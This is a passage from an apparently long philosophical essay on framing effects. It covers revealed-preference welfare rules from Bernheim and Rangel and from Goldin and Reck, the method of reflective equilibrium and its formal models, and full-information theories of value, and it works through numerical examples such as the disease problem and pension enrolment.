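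The notation doesn't determine which features of a case are frames. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker who picks a husband for a woman from a set of men. Which man is a good match depends on the woman, so she isn't just a frame, even though the notation would allow her to be written as f.

One way to rank options is to put x above y if the person picks x over y in every frame. Salant and Rubinstein show that this ranking can misrepresent what the person likes. In one example, a shopper multiplies how much she likes each product by the number of advertisements she has seen for it, and buys the product with the highest score. Enough advertising can make her buy anything, so no product ranks above any other, even though she likes some much more than others. Another shopper considers only the first few products he notices, and the number he considers varies. For him, one product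 ranks above another only if he likes it better and also notices it sooner. The ranking depends on both his tastes and his attention, and an observer who has only the ranking can't separate the two.

### Bernheim and Rangel's rule

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) bases a theory of welfare on a similar ranking. Under its rule, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame or the other options. If some frame leads her to choose y when x is available, the rule does not rank x above y.

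Under this rule, if someone would pick an option from a set in any of the frames that count, no other option in that set ranks above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs. The ranking also can't go in a circle, with a above b, b above c and c above a, because then the person could never choose any of the three when all were available, and she has to choose something.

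The more the frames change people's answers, the fewer pairs of options the rule can rank. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. The median price was $3.12 among students who chose between receiving a mug and receiving money, and $7.12 among those who already had the mug and could sell it back. Suppose one student would have given both prices. The rule ranks the mug above $3 and $8 above the mug, but it does not rank the mug against $5.

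The disease problem has only two options, so there is no such middle ground. The rule ranks neither programme above the other for a student whose choice would change with the wording. It does rank them for students who would choose the same programme under both wordings, but the experiment can't identify those students. Testing more frames may reverse more choices and so remove more rankings, but it can't restore a ranking that an earlier frame removed.

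Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity, but they allow researchers to discard choices that people made without understanding their options. Suppose a man chooses x when he hears the options described, but y when he has to read part of the description in a dark room. His choice of x is the better guide to his preferences. Similarly, a researcher could discard the answers of people who took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. There is no such reason to discard either answer from a student who understood both wordings and still switched. For Bernheim and Rangel, asking her which answer she stands by doesn't solve the problem, because her reply is another choice made in its own frame.

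### Goldin and Reck's method

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, get further by assuming more. Their method, which appeared in a journal in 2020, covers choices between two options under two frames, and each person has to answer only once. It rests on four main assumptions:

1. **The frame does not alter what anyone prefers.** If people choose hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season isn't a frame, because it changes which one they want.
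2. **Which frame people see is unrelated to how they would answer.** Assigning the frames at random ensures this.
3. **Consistent choosers choose what they prefer.** A consistent chooser is someone who would pick the same option under both frames.
4. **The frame pushes everyone the same way or not at all.** Nobody picks the sure programme only when the wording favours the gamble.

Goldin and Reck also assume that at least some people are consistent and that everyone prefers one option to the other.

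The fourth assumption does most of the work. If it holds, anyone who chooses against the frame must be a consistent chooser. A student who picks the sure programme after reading about deaths would also have picked it after reading about lives saved. The calculation then goes as follows, where L is the lower of the two shares choosing an option and H is the higher:

1. L is the share of people who choose the option even when the frame discourages it, so they would choose it under both frames.
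2. 1 − H is the share who reject it even when the frame encourages it, so they would reject it under both.
3. The share of consistent choosers is therefore L + (1 − H).
4. The share of consistent choosers who prefer the option is L ÷ (L + 1 − H).

In the disease problem, 22% chose the sure programme when they read about deaths and 72% when they read about lives saved. So 22% choose it under both wordings, 28% choose the gamble under both, and the other 50% switch. Of the 50% who choose consistently, 44% (22 ÷ 50) prefer the sure programme.

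That figure is imprecise because only about 150 students saw each wording. The formula for sampling error in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which makes the 95% confidence interval roughly 34% to 54%. Because this interval includes 50%, the experiment can't establish which programme a majority of consistent choosers preferred.

The uncertainty is much greater for the whole group, even with perfect data. Without further assumptions, the share of students who prefer the sure programme could be anywhere from 22%, if all the switchers prefer the gamble, to 72%, if they all prefer the sure programme.

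### Averaging the two frames

Averaging the two results instead gives 47%, but the average counts half of the switchers on each side, which pulls it towards 50%. This makes little difference in the disease problem, because the consistent choosers were fairly evenly split. If 90% of them had preferred the sure programme and half of all the students had still switched, the average would have been only 70%. Goldin and Reck point out that this could decide a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. Randomly giving half the voters each wording, which would seem fair, could defeat a proposal that nearly all the consistent voters support.

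An equal average gives the correct share for the whole group if the switchers' own preferences are evenly divided, and it is a reasonable guess when nothing is known about them. The average here, 47%, is the midpoint of the range from 22% to 72%, so it can't be wrong by more than 25 points if the four assumptions hold. It also correctly predicts how many people will choose the sure programme if they meet the two wordings equally often, but this is a prediction about choices, half of which depend on the wording.

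### How the assumptions fare in the disease problem

Some students may react against the wording, which would break the fourth assumption. The formula counts them as consistent choosers, split equally between the options, which also pulls the result towards 50%. With the disease figures, the true share of consistent choosers who prefer the sure programme could then be anywhere from 0% to 44%, and the share of the whole group from 0% to 94%. People who answer at random have a similar effect. Some people probably do answer at random, given how many verdicts change within a week.

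The first assumption fails if readers take the wording as information about how good the programme is. If people construct a preference only when asked, the switchers may have no fixed preference to measure. Indifference is also a problem, because a student who thinks the programmes are equally good could choose the sure one twice out of habit.

The third assumption is risky because researchers can only establish that people are consistent under the frames they have tested. Goldin and Reck describe people who choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Some take the smaller payment whichever option is the default, so they count as consistent. But they may be acting on impatience that they would reject if they decided further ahead. The method removes the effect of the default but not the effect of this impatience.

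### Extending the result to people who switch

To narrow the range for the whole group, a researcher has to make an assumption about the switchers' preferences. The simplest is that they split the same way as the consistent choosers' preferences, which would make 44% the figure for everyone. Goldin and Reck think this will often be false. For example, people with strong preferences may be harder to sway, and most of those people may prefer the same option.

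A weaker assumption is that switchers resemble consistent choosers of the same age, income or education. The difference can be large. Suppose the students in the disease problem came from two equally large courses, with these invented results:

| | Sure programme, deaths wording | Sure programme, saved wording | Consistent | Consistent choosers who prefer the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
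| Course A | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Course B | 4% | 84% | 20% | 20% |
| Both together | 22% | 72% | 50% | 44% |

If the switchers in each course have the same preferences as the consistent choosers in that course, 35% of all the students prefer the sure programme. The 44% figure was higher because most of the consistent choosers were in Course A.

Goldin and Reck also suggest changing how easily the frame sways people without changing what they prefer, for example by putting them under time pressure or making them remember a ten-digit number while they choose. The researcher applies the formula with and without this added difficulty and looks at the people who are consistent only without it. This shows what at least some of the switchers prefer.

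Full descriptions might serve the same purpose for the disease problem, since they narrowed the gap between wordings in DeKay's experiment. His results imply that, with the usual descriptions, 52% of people would choose the sure option under both wordings and 24% would choose the gamble under both. With complete descriptions, the figures are 65% and 25%, so nearly all of the additional 14% who became consistent prefer the sure option. This calculation is rough because it relies on small differences between groups, and it is valid only if the fuller description didn't change anyone's preference. Telling people to reflect would be less useful, because it did not make Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants less susceptible to the frame.

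### Pension enrolment

Goldin and Reck applied their methods to 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees joined the firm's pension plan only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out. Participation was 49.1% under the first policy and 85.9% under the second.

The firm did not assign the policies at random, but employees hired before and after the change were similar in the characteristics it recorded. Enrolment was also higher under the second policy in every group that Goldin and Reck could examine, as expected if the default pushes everyone the same way. This check is only partial because a few people in each group could still have reacted against the default.

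By the formula, 49.1% would enrol under either policy and 14.1% under neither, so 63.2% were consistent. Of these, 77.7% preferred to enrol. The result for all employees depends on what else one assumes:

| Assumption | Employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Some employees may react against the default | At least 35.0% |
| The default pushes everyone the same way or not at all | 49.1% to 85.9% |
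| In addition, consistent employees are at least as likely as switchers to prefer enrolment | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Switchers have the same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| Employees resist the default only if the choice matters enough to them to be worth the effort | 69.2% |

Goldin and Reck have some evidence for the third row, because groups where more employees were consistent also had more who preferred to enrol. Better-paid employees were more likely to be consistent and to prefer enrolling. The last two rows are based on quite different explanations of why people switch, but in both, a clear majority wanted the pension.

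Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most consistent choosers preferred not to enrol. Impatience could explain this, in which case their choices would not show what they really prefer. But employees could keep the firm's contributions only after two years, so people who expected to leave sooner had good reason not to enrol. Consistent with this, enrolment was most popular in the groups most likely to still be at the firm two years later.

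### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object to a wider practice they call preference purification, in which economists treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. They think these economists picture a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent is supposed to have consistent preferences that the shell distorts, but nobody offers a psychological explanation of how the agent comes to have them.

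They agree that some choices are clearly mistakes. A household on a needlessly expensive electricity tariff pays more for the same electricity, so an observer can rank the tariffs without knowing the household's tastes. Already owning the mug also seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and correct reasoning might not lead to either price.

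The objection mostly doesn't apply to Bernheim and Rangel, because they define welfare by choices and make no claim about what causes those choices. Even when they discard a choice as a mistake, they mean that the person misunderstood what the options were. The drawback is that their rule ranks very few options against each other.

Goldin and Reck are more open to this objection because they assume that everyone has a preference, including the people who switch. They define a preference as how far an option furthers a person's objectives. But they allow anyone who doubts that switchers have preferences worth counting to restrict the analysis to consistent choosers. In the disease problem, the 44% figure would still hold, but the range from 22% to 72%, which includes switchers, would be meaningless.

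Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, usually understood as whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality can explain the point of purifying preferences without assuming an inner agent. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't supply the missing preference. A student who switches could make her attitudes fit together equally well by choosing the sure programme under both wordings or the gamble under both.

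### From preferences to moral verdicts

The third assumption means something different when the answers are moral verdicts. An employee is a fairly good authority on whether she wants a pension, so a choice she would make under either default is decent evidence of what is good for her. If someone condemns an act under every wording, that is good evidence that he thinks it wrong, but it doesn't show that the act is wrong, because a bigot's verdicts can be consistent too. At best, the calculation gives the verdicts people would reach without the influence of one particular frame. This is closer to what philosophers want if they believe moral truth depends on people's attitudes.

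Bernheim and Rangel's refusal to overrule people's choices is also less appealing in ethics. Deferring to people makes sense when they are choosing for themselves, but the students in the disease problem were choosing for 600 strangers.

Deciding what counts as a frame also becomes harder. Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a feature of a choice as part of the frame if it would change when a planner made the choice on the person's behalf. A car's colour stays the same whoever picks the car, so it belongs to the option, while the chooser's identity belongs to the frame. But in ethics, who acts can be relevant. A father who sacrifices his daughter arguably does something worse than a stranger who sacrifices her, yet under this test the difference would count as framing.

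An employer can reasonably set the default to what most employees want, since each can still opt out. If 56% of consistent choosers favour the gamble in the disease problem, that is a fact about public opinion. It is evidence that the gamble is better only if people who resist the wording also have better judgement, which the experiments don't show. A person may resist a frame because she has thought carefully about the case or because she never changes her mind.

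The calculation also cannot help someone who notices that her verdict changes with the wording. It could tell her what share of similar people prefer each programme, but not which of her two answers to give up. It is more useful to a ministry, which could report that 22% of the public favour the sure programme under either wording, 28% favour the gamble under either, and the other 50% give answers that depend on the wording, instead of announcing that 47% favour the sure programme. This breakdown assumes that the wording pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

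## The method of reflective equilibrium

If someone's verdict changes with the wording, most moral philosophers would advise her to consider her other beliefs. Nelson Goodman described such a procedure in 1954 to justify rules of inference in logic. Rawls brought it into ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and says philosophers use it far more often than they explicitly endorse it.

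### The procedure

A person who follows the method goes through these steps:

1. Collect considered judgements, the ones she makes calmly, carefully and with nothing to gain. They can be particular ("it is wrong to push the man") or general ("slavery is unjust").
2. Propose principles that would account for these judgements and also give answers in new cases.
3. Look for conflicts, where a principle implies something she rejects.
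4. Revise the principle or the judgement, whichever seems less credible on reflection.
5. Bring in whatever else bears on the choice, such as rival principles, philosophical arguments, psychology and economics.
6. Go back to step 2, and continue until judgements and principles agree.

A narrow reflective equilibrium leaves out the fifth step. The person looks for principles that fit her initial judgements, and changes those judgements only to remove irregularities. Carl Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, compares the result to a grammar that describes how someone speaks, so a bigot's narrow equilibrium would accurately describe his bigotry.

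Rawls described the narrow form but did not endorse it. He and Norman Daniels defended a wide form, in which a person considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and may abandon much of what she first thought. Daniels's 1979 definition, which Rettig (2017) quotes in *Reflective Equilibrium: Justification without Intuitions*, requires coherence among three sets of beliefs: considered moral judgements, moral principles and background theories.

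Daniels added that the background theories need some support of their own. Suppose someone defends a ban on killing with a theory about the dignity of persons, and her only reason to accept the theory is that killing seems wrong to her. The theory then gives her original judgement no further support.

Rawls doubted that anyone could complete a wide equilibrium, which would mean considering every plausible set of principles and every relevant argument. In practice he compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals.

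### A trolley verdict against a principle

Suppose Anna believes three things:

- In Switch, it is permissible to divert the trolley.
- In Footbridge, it is wrong to push the man.
- It is always wrong to kill one person to save others.

The principle explains Anna's verdict on Footbridge but contradicts her verdict on Switch. She could keep both verdicts by replacing the principle with the doctrine of double effect, under which killing as a means is wrong but killing as a side effect is sometimes permissible. She still has to test the new principle on other cases, such as Loop, where hitting the man is the means of saving the five. If she thinks diverting the trolley is permissible there too, she has a new conflict to resolve.

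Alternatively, she could keep the principle and give up her verdict on Switch. Judith Thomson, who had long accepted that a bystander may divert the trolley, argued in 2008 that he may not. She imagined that the bystander could also send the trolley towards himself. If he would not sacrifice himself, she reasoned, he may not sacrifice a stranger. Someone who finds this convincing has a reason to give up the verdict apart from wanting to save the principle.

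Both solutions are consistent, and good philosophers have defended each. But whether Anna has a conflict to resolve may depend on the order in which she considered the cases. If she had judged Footbridge first, she might also have condemned diverting the trolley. Her principle would then have fitted both verdicts, and she would have had no reason to look for Thomson's argument or the doctrine of double effect. Rawls accepted that a person's starting judgements and the course of her reflection may affect the principles she ends up with.

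### A formal model

Critics often complain that descriptions of the method are too vague to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) responded in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* with a model that a computer can run. It contains a fixed list of sentences and a record of which sentences imply which. An imaginary agent accepts some of these sentences, which are her commitments, and has a theory made up of one or more principles from the same list. Her commitments may contradict one another in ways she hasn't noticed, but her theory has to be consistent.

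Three measures determine how good her position is, each with a maximum of 1:

- **Account** is how well the theory matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds a penalty of 1. Each implication of the theory that the agent has not yet accepted adds 0.3. If the penalties sum to *a* and the list has *N* sentences, not counting negations, the score is A = 1 − (a/N)².
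- **Systematicity** is how much the theory implies with how few principles. With *p* principles that together imply *c* sentences, themselves included, the score is S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)².
- **Faithfulness** is how far the agent has kept her starting commitments. Each one that she has dropped or now denies adds a penalty of 1, and new commitments cost nothing. If the penalties sum to *f*, the score is F = 1 − (f/N)².

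The achievement function, Z, combines the three. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues set Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F. The simulation alternates between finding the theory that gives the highest Z for the current commitments and finding the commitments that give the highest Z for that theory. It stops when neither step changes anything. This always happens eventually, because the number of possible positions is finite and no step can lower Z.

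Their examples use seven sentences with no content, but it helps to think of two as rival principles, P and Q, and the other five as verdicts on cases. P implies verdicts 1, 2 and 3 and the denial of verdict 4. Q implies verdicts 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of verdict 2.

| The agent starts with | She ends with |
|---|---|
| Verdicts 1, 2 and 3 | P, and all three verdicts |
| Q, and verdicts 1, 2 and 3 | P, and all three verdicts; she rejects Q |
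| All five verdicts | P or Q, depending on a random choice; she gives up the verdicts that don't fit |
| Verdicts 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the denial of verdict 4 | P, and everything she started with except verdict 5 |

In the second row, the starting commitments contradict one another, because Q implies that verdict 2 is false. With those commitments fixed, Z is 0.982 if the theory is P and 0.940 if it is Q, so the agent adopts P. She then accepts everything P implies, including the denial of Q, which raises Z to 0.998. If she had kept Q but accepted everything else P implies, Z would have been 0.993.

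That last comparison depends on the weights. Keeping Q lowers the account score by exactly as much as it raises the faithfulness score, so the agent would have kept Q if faithfulness had counted for more than account. Beisbart and colleagues conclude more generally that nobody can judge whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative without first specifying how much weight the starting judgements have. They leave open how to choose the weights.

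The alternating steps usually reach the best position available. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% ended with the highest possible Z. In three-quarters of those, the theory implied all of the agent's commitments and nothing else, a result Beisbart and colleagues call a full equilibrium.

The model represents the narrow form of the method and treats all commitments as equally firm. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model and found that their behaviour varied too much with the weights and the number of sentences to allow any general conclusion about their performance.

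### Whether different starting points lead to the same end

Andreas Freivogel used the model to test the complaint that the method does nothing to bring people into agreement. He generated 13,000 random networks of seven sentences and ran the simulation from two random starting points in each, counting only full equilibria. About 77% of the starting points that led to any full equilibrium led to exactly one. When both starting points in a network led to exactly one, they reached the same equilibrium in only 27% of pairs.

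Agreement did increase in a weaker sense. The share of pairs that were compatible, meaning that one agent could have accepted both sets of commitments without contradiction, rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Some of this increase comes from agents removing their own contradictions, since a position that contradicts itself is incompatible with any other. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application*, report Freivogel's conclusion that the method promotes consensus, and that several positions may sometimes be equally justified.

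Freivogel also tested the more extreme charge that the method can justify anything. In 30 further networks he tried every possible starting point, and typically about 870 of them led to only 22 different full equilibria. So the method rules out most positions. But in all 30 networks, every sentence belonged to at least one of these equilibria and its negation belonged to another. If one of the sentences were "diverting the trolley is wrong", some starting point would have led to a full equilibrium that included it, and another to one that included its denial.

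Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, got less encouraging results from a different model. Their agents judge cases one at a time, much as philosophers do with thought experiments. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle is a typical case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an agent's intuition about a case conflicts with her principle, she can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, or change either the typical case or the limit.

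Each agent in this model is certain to reach an equilibrium, but the agents in a group of ten rarely all reached the same one, even when they had much in common, such as a starting principle, a way of resolving conflicts or the order in which they considered the cases. This may be partly because agents can never revisit a case they have accepted or rejected, which gives early cases a lasting influence. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule to make individual equilibrium easier to reach, but people who follow the method can reconsider earlier cases. In a later version, where agents could see how others had classified a case, groups that communicated more were more likely to agree on a principle.

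Agreement of this kind may reflect similar starting judgements, so it is not a sign that the shared view is correct. In Freivogel's simulations, agents who started closer together tended to finish closer together. If everyone in a group has heard about a disease only in terms of deaths, their starting judgements will probably be more alike than if half had heard about survivors. The shared wording would then make agreement easier to reach without making the result more reliable.

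### Distorted judgements as input

The main objection to reflective equilibrium is that if the initial judgements are distorted, the final principles will be too. The philosopher Richard Brandt wrote in 1979 that a firm moral conviction may have no better standing than fiction, and asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. In 1985 he complained that the method seemed to be little more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

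Framing experiments make this objection harder to dismiss. Norbert Paulo discussed the objection in a 2020 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia cites for the point that people's judgements vary with factors they consider irrelevant. Anna, for example, would presumably agree that reading about a footbridge first does not make diverting a trolley worse.

The formal model shows how errors can survive. Suppose that verdicts 1, 2 and 3 in the first row of the table are all mistakes that one frame produced. They fit P perfectly, so the agent adopts P, keeps all three and reaches a Z of 1, the highest possible score. Suppose also that Q, in the second row, is her only true belief. She gives it up because it conflicts with mistakes that support one another.

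Coherence among judgements is good evidence when they are unlikely to share a mistake. Three witnesses who tell the same story are much less convincing if they prepared their statements together than if they have never met. A frame that affects a whole family of cases weakens the evidence in the same way, because it can make judgements about those cases agree by distorting them all alike.

Defenders of the method can try to keep distorted judgements out from the start. Restricting the input to considered judgements does little about framing, because philosophers who were given time and told to reflect were still susceptible to it. The philosopher Folke Tersman has proposed a stricter rule, summarised by Brun and colleagues, that a judgement does not count as considered if someone equally competent disagrees with it. This would probably exclude both answers to the disease problem, because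 equally competent people who read the other wording would often disagree. As Tersman acknowledges, the rule leaves fewer judgements for choosing between rival principles, so more than one set of principles may fit them.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies instead that the justification comes from how people later examine and modify their judgements in the light of possible principles. This is a fair answer to critics who think the method treats first impressions as final. But people modify a judgement only if they have a reason to, and they may have none if their errors support one another.

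Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, worry that defenders answer each objection with a slightly different version of the method. Beisbart and Brun look for a single version that can answer every objection, and argue that one is possible if defenders stop tying the method to the view that coherence alone justifies beliefs.

### Knight's defence

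Knight defends a wide and radical form of the method, in which people may revise any judgement on reflection, however committed to it they were at first. The method requires them to find out what other people think, inside and outside their own society, to try to explain the disagreements, and to seek out experiences that might offset their biases. Knight gives the example of a white middle-class man watching a film about the lives of black working-class women. Similarly, someone who has always discussed a policy in terms of deaths could spend time with descriptions of the survivors.

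Knight would also let people include judgements they feel unsure about, which Rawls left out. Suppose two principles give opposite verdicts on ten cases, and someone weakly accepts all ten verdicts of the first but is certain of one verdict of the second. If only confident judgements count, the second principle has one judgement in its favour and the first has none. Knight thinks it would be bizarre to ignore the other ten before reflection has begun. The framing research gives him some support, since philosophers who reported stable opinions were no less susceptible to framing than the rest, so confidence is a poor filter. However, including hesitant judgements may let in more framing effects, which tend to be weaker where people have strong attitudes.

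Knight argues, against Brandt, that someone's belief in a moral claim after careful thought is some evidence for it, though weak. On some theories of ethics, moral truth depends partly on what people believe, and nobody can be sure that all these theories are false. On others, moral truth is independent of people, but reflection may bring them closer to it. Since no observation can settle what is right, he thinks that even weak evidence may be decisive.

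This reply works better for ordinary convictions than for judgements that depend on a frame. If Anna would sincerely approve of diverting the trolley after one sequence of cases and condemn it after another, her belief in her current verdict is little reason to prefer it to the other.

Knight also answers the charge that the method preserves prejudice. A person who has to compare her views with other people's, and with theories about how upbringing shapes opinion, is likely to notice if a judgement merely reflects outdated ideas about religion or sex. He concedes that some prejudices are deep enough to survive the fullest reflection, but says that every other method of justification in ethics has the same limitation. If he is right that no better method exists, that is a good reason to use this one, but it doesn't show that the results are mostly correct.

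### Using framing research inside the method

The most direct reply to the objection is that research on framing is itself something a person should consider in wide equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the person would learn about order and framing effects from psychological theories and could then compensate for them.

Suppose Anna reads that people judge diverting the trolley in Switch more harshly after considering Footbridge. She can give her verdict on Switch less weight and rely more on judgements that change less, such as the judgement that saving five lives counts in favour of diverting the trolley. She can do this even if she remains susceptible to the effect. This matters because philosophers who already knew about framing effects were as susceptible as those who did not.

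It is harder to say what she should replace it with, since the research doesn't show which order produces the better verdict. If she sets the verdict aside, she loses the judgement that made her question her principle. A ban on killing one person to save others and the doctrine of double effect both condemn pushing the man, so she can't use her verdict on Footbridge to choose between them.

She also has to decide whether the order of the cases is irrelevant, because Footbridge may have drawn her attention to something that matters in Switch. A similar question arises with Peter Singer's argument that people object to pushing the man because their ancestors evolved to react against violence at close quarters. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing became possible a million years ago or two hundred years ago. This is itself a moral judgement, though a plausible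 one, and Anna needs to weigh it against the others.

Critics including Singer and Paulo find the method nearly empty because its defenders respond to every good criticism by incorporating it into the method. Scanlon partly agrees, but he thinks the method has some content because it prohibits people from declaring one class of judgements justified in advance or excluding another from the start. On his view, Anna should include her verdict on Switch in the process and give it up if the evidence against it is strong enough. This rule is sensible and lets Anna use psychological evidence, but she would detect a framing effect mostly through that evidence rather than through the method.

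### Errors that agree with one another

Reflective equilibrium works best on isolated inconsistencies. If someone accepts ten judgements that fit a principle and one that doesn't, she will notice the exception and have to defend it or give it up. But the exception is not always the mistake. A slaveholder's son who felt that slavery was wrong, against everything else he had learned, would have had an isolated judgement. If he followed the method, he could keep that judgement if he held it firmly enough or found an argument for it, but its conflict with his other beliefs would count against it.

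Errors that are consistent with one another are much harder to find. Suppose a health official's briefings always describe outcomes in terms of deaths. She favours the gamble in the disease problem, an untested vaccine over a moderately effective one, and a risky evacuation over a partial one. From these judgements she derives the principle that a chance of saving everyone is better than the certainty of losing some. The principle fits every case she has considered, so she finds no conflict and has no reason to revise anything.

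A single briefing about survivors or an article about Tversky and Kahneman might be enough to disturb this equilibrium. Either would give her a reason to doubt all three judgements at once. But she can only doubt her judgements in this way if she or someone else has noticed the frame behind them.

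## What a fully informed person would judge

Some philosophers would say that the health official is mistaken whether or not anyone notices the frame in her briefings. They define the right answer as what she would judge or want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. This approach, called idealisation, sets a standard that a person can fail to meet even when all her beliefs fit together.

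Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. On this test, if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that one does more for her well-being. A moral realist could accept the test as a good way to find out what is valuable. Idealising theorists usually make the stronger claim that the thing is good *because* the informed person would want it.

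### Who the ideal judge is

The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. His observer has six features:

- He knows every non-moral fact, so ignorance can't mislead him. Firth left out moral facts because including them would make the definition circular.
- He imagines all these facts at once, as vividly as if he were seeing them, so he doesn't neglect people who are out of sight.
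- He has no stake in particular people or things, which prevents partiality.
- He feels no emotion towards particular people, so he doesn't judge out of anger or affection.
- He is consistent, so he doesn't give opposite verdicts on cases that are alike.
- In all other respects he is a normal human being. This removes no distortion, but without it he might have no reactions at all.

The observer would see immediately that the two wordings of the disease problem describe the same programmes, and his preference could not change with the wording. But nothing on the list determines which programme he would prefer. That depends on his normal human reactions, which the wording changes in everyone else.

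Richard Brandt's 1979 theory is about which of a person's own desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments. The repetition is meant to weaken attitudes that one reminder might not, such as a contempt for manual work picked up in childhood. Brandt also ruled out evaluative language, rewards and the influence of prestigious people, so that only facts and logic could change the person's desires.

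Peter Railton's 1986 version makes the ideal person an advisor. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes his definition, in which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no cognitive errors or mistakes about the means to his ends. Treating the ideal person as an advisor avoids a problem that full information creates, because someone who knows everything has no use for a map but can see that his less informed self needs one.

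David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if people would want to desire it after imagining as fully as possible what it would be like. Imagining it this way corrects for judging it by its label or by hearsay. Requiring that people want to have the desire excludes cravings they would rather not have, such as an addict's. Lewis did not require his ideal judge to know every truth, as Sobel points out, because many truths add nothing to a sense of what an option would be like.

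Michael Smith argued in 1994 that people have reason to do what a fully rational version of themselves would want them to do. That version has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has revised its desires until they form a coherent and justifiable whole. This revision removes desires that fit nothing else the person cares about, much as reflective equilibrium does for judgements. Smith expected that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things in the same circumstances, an assumption the other theories of a person's own good don't need.

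### The facts have to come in some form

In 1988, David Velleman objected to Brandt's theory on the grounds that facts have no single correct representation. A person can take in the facts about a famine as a death toll, a photograph or the story of one child. All three may be accurate and vivid, but they may leave her wanting different things. Brandt's ban on evaluative language does not help much, because "400 people will die" contains no evaluative word.

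A person also has to learn the facts in some order. Going over them again reduces the influence of the facts learned first only if the person can still change their reaction, and people who have settled on an answer often give it again.

One solution would be to present the facts in every accurate form and count only the desires that persist across all of them. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule for choices, this gives no answer when a person's desires depend on the form. Using only the most vivid form would instead favour whatever is easiest to picture, such as a patient's joint pain over a survival rate two percentage points higher.

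When the question is what an experience would be like, a better reply is that having the experience is the most accurate way to represent it. Someone who wonders whether she would enjoy life on a farm learns more by living on one for a year than by reading about it. So there could be a best way to present facts about a person's own life. This reply helps less with the disease problem, where the ideal judge would have to live through the futures of all 600 people under both programmes.

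### Living every life

Even to judge what is good for one person, the judge would need to experience a great many lives. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that this makes the approach unworkable. If the judge lives the possible lives one after another and remembers them all, earlier lives change how later ones feel. In Sobel's example, a judge who has experienced a few of a person's possible first kisses can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone.

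Suppose instead that the judge forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Each life then feels as it should while it lasts. But the judge may rate the same life differently from within different lives, and somebody still has to combine these ratings. The deeper reason for Sobel's doubt, given in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, is that human limitations help shape people's capacity to value things, and full information removes those limitations.

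Rosati (1995) reached a similar conclusion by considering what different lives require of a person's character. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Each life cultivates or stifles the sensibilities that the person would use to appreciate it, so the choice is unlike one between licorice and peach ice cream. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

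### Two careers in two orders

A simplified version of Norlin's choice, with invented numbers, shows how the order could decide the verdict. Elena is 25 and is choosing between hospice nursing and a job closing down failed companies. Nursing would make her more sensitive to other people's feelings, and the other job would make her less so. Her sensitivity is now 5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

- A career in nursing moves her sensitivity halfway from its current level to 10. A career closing companies moves it halfway to 0.
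- She scores each career when it ends. Nursing gets a score equal to her sensitivity, because a nurse who notices little gets little from the work. Closing companies gets 10 minus her sensitivity.

An ideal procedure lets her live through both careers before she decides. Her character carries over from one to the next.

| | Nursing first | Closing companies first |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity after the first career | 7.5 | 2.5 |
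| Score for the first career | Nursing: 7.5 | Closing companies: 7.5 |
| Sensitivity after the second career | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Score for the second career | Closing companies: 6.25 | Nursing: 6.25 |
| Career with the higher score | Nursing | Closing companies |

Elena samples the same two careers whatever the order, and she makes no mistake about either one. She prefers whichever she samples first, because it shapes who she is when she samples the second.

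The result also depends on when she gives her verdict. If she starts with nursing and gives her verdict only at the end, her sensitivity is 3.75. She then scores nursing at 3.75 and closing companies at 6.25, so she prefers closing companies. Averaging the scores from the two orders gives a tie at 6.875. Resetting her character between the careers also gives a tie, at 7.5 each, but the two scores then come from people with different sensibilities.

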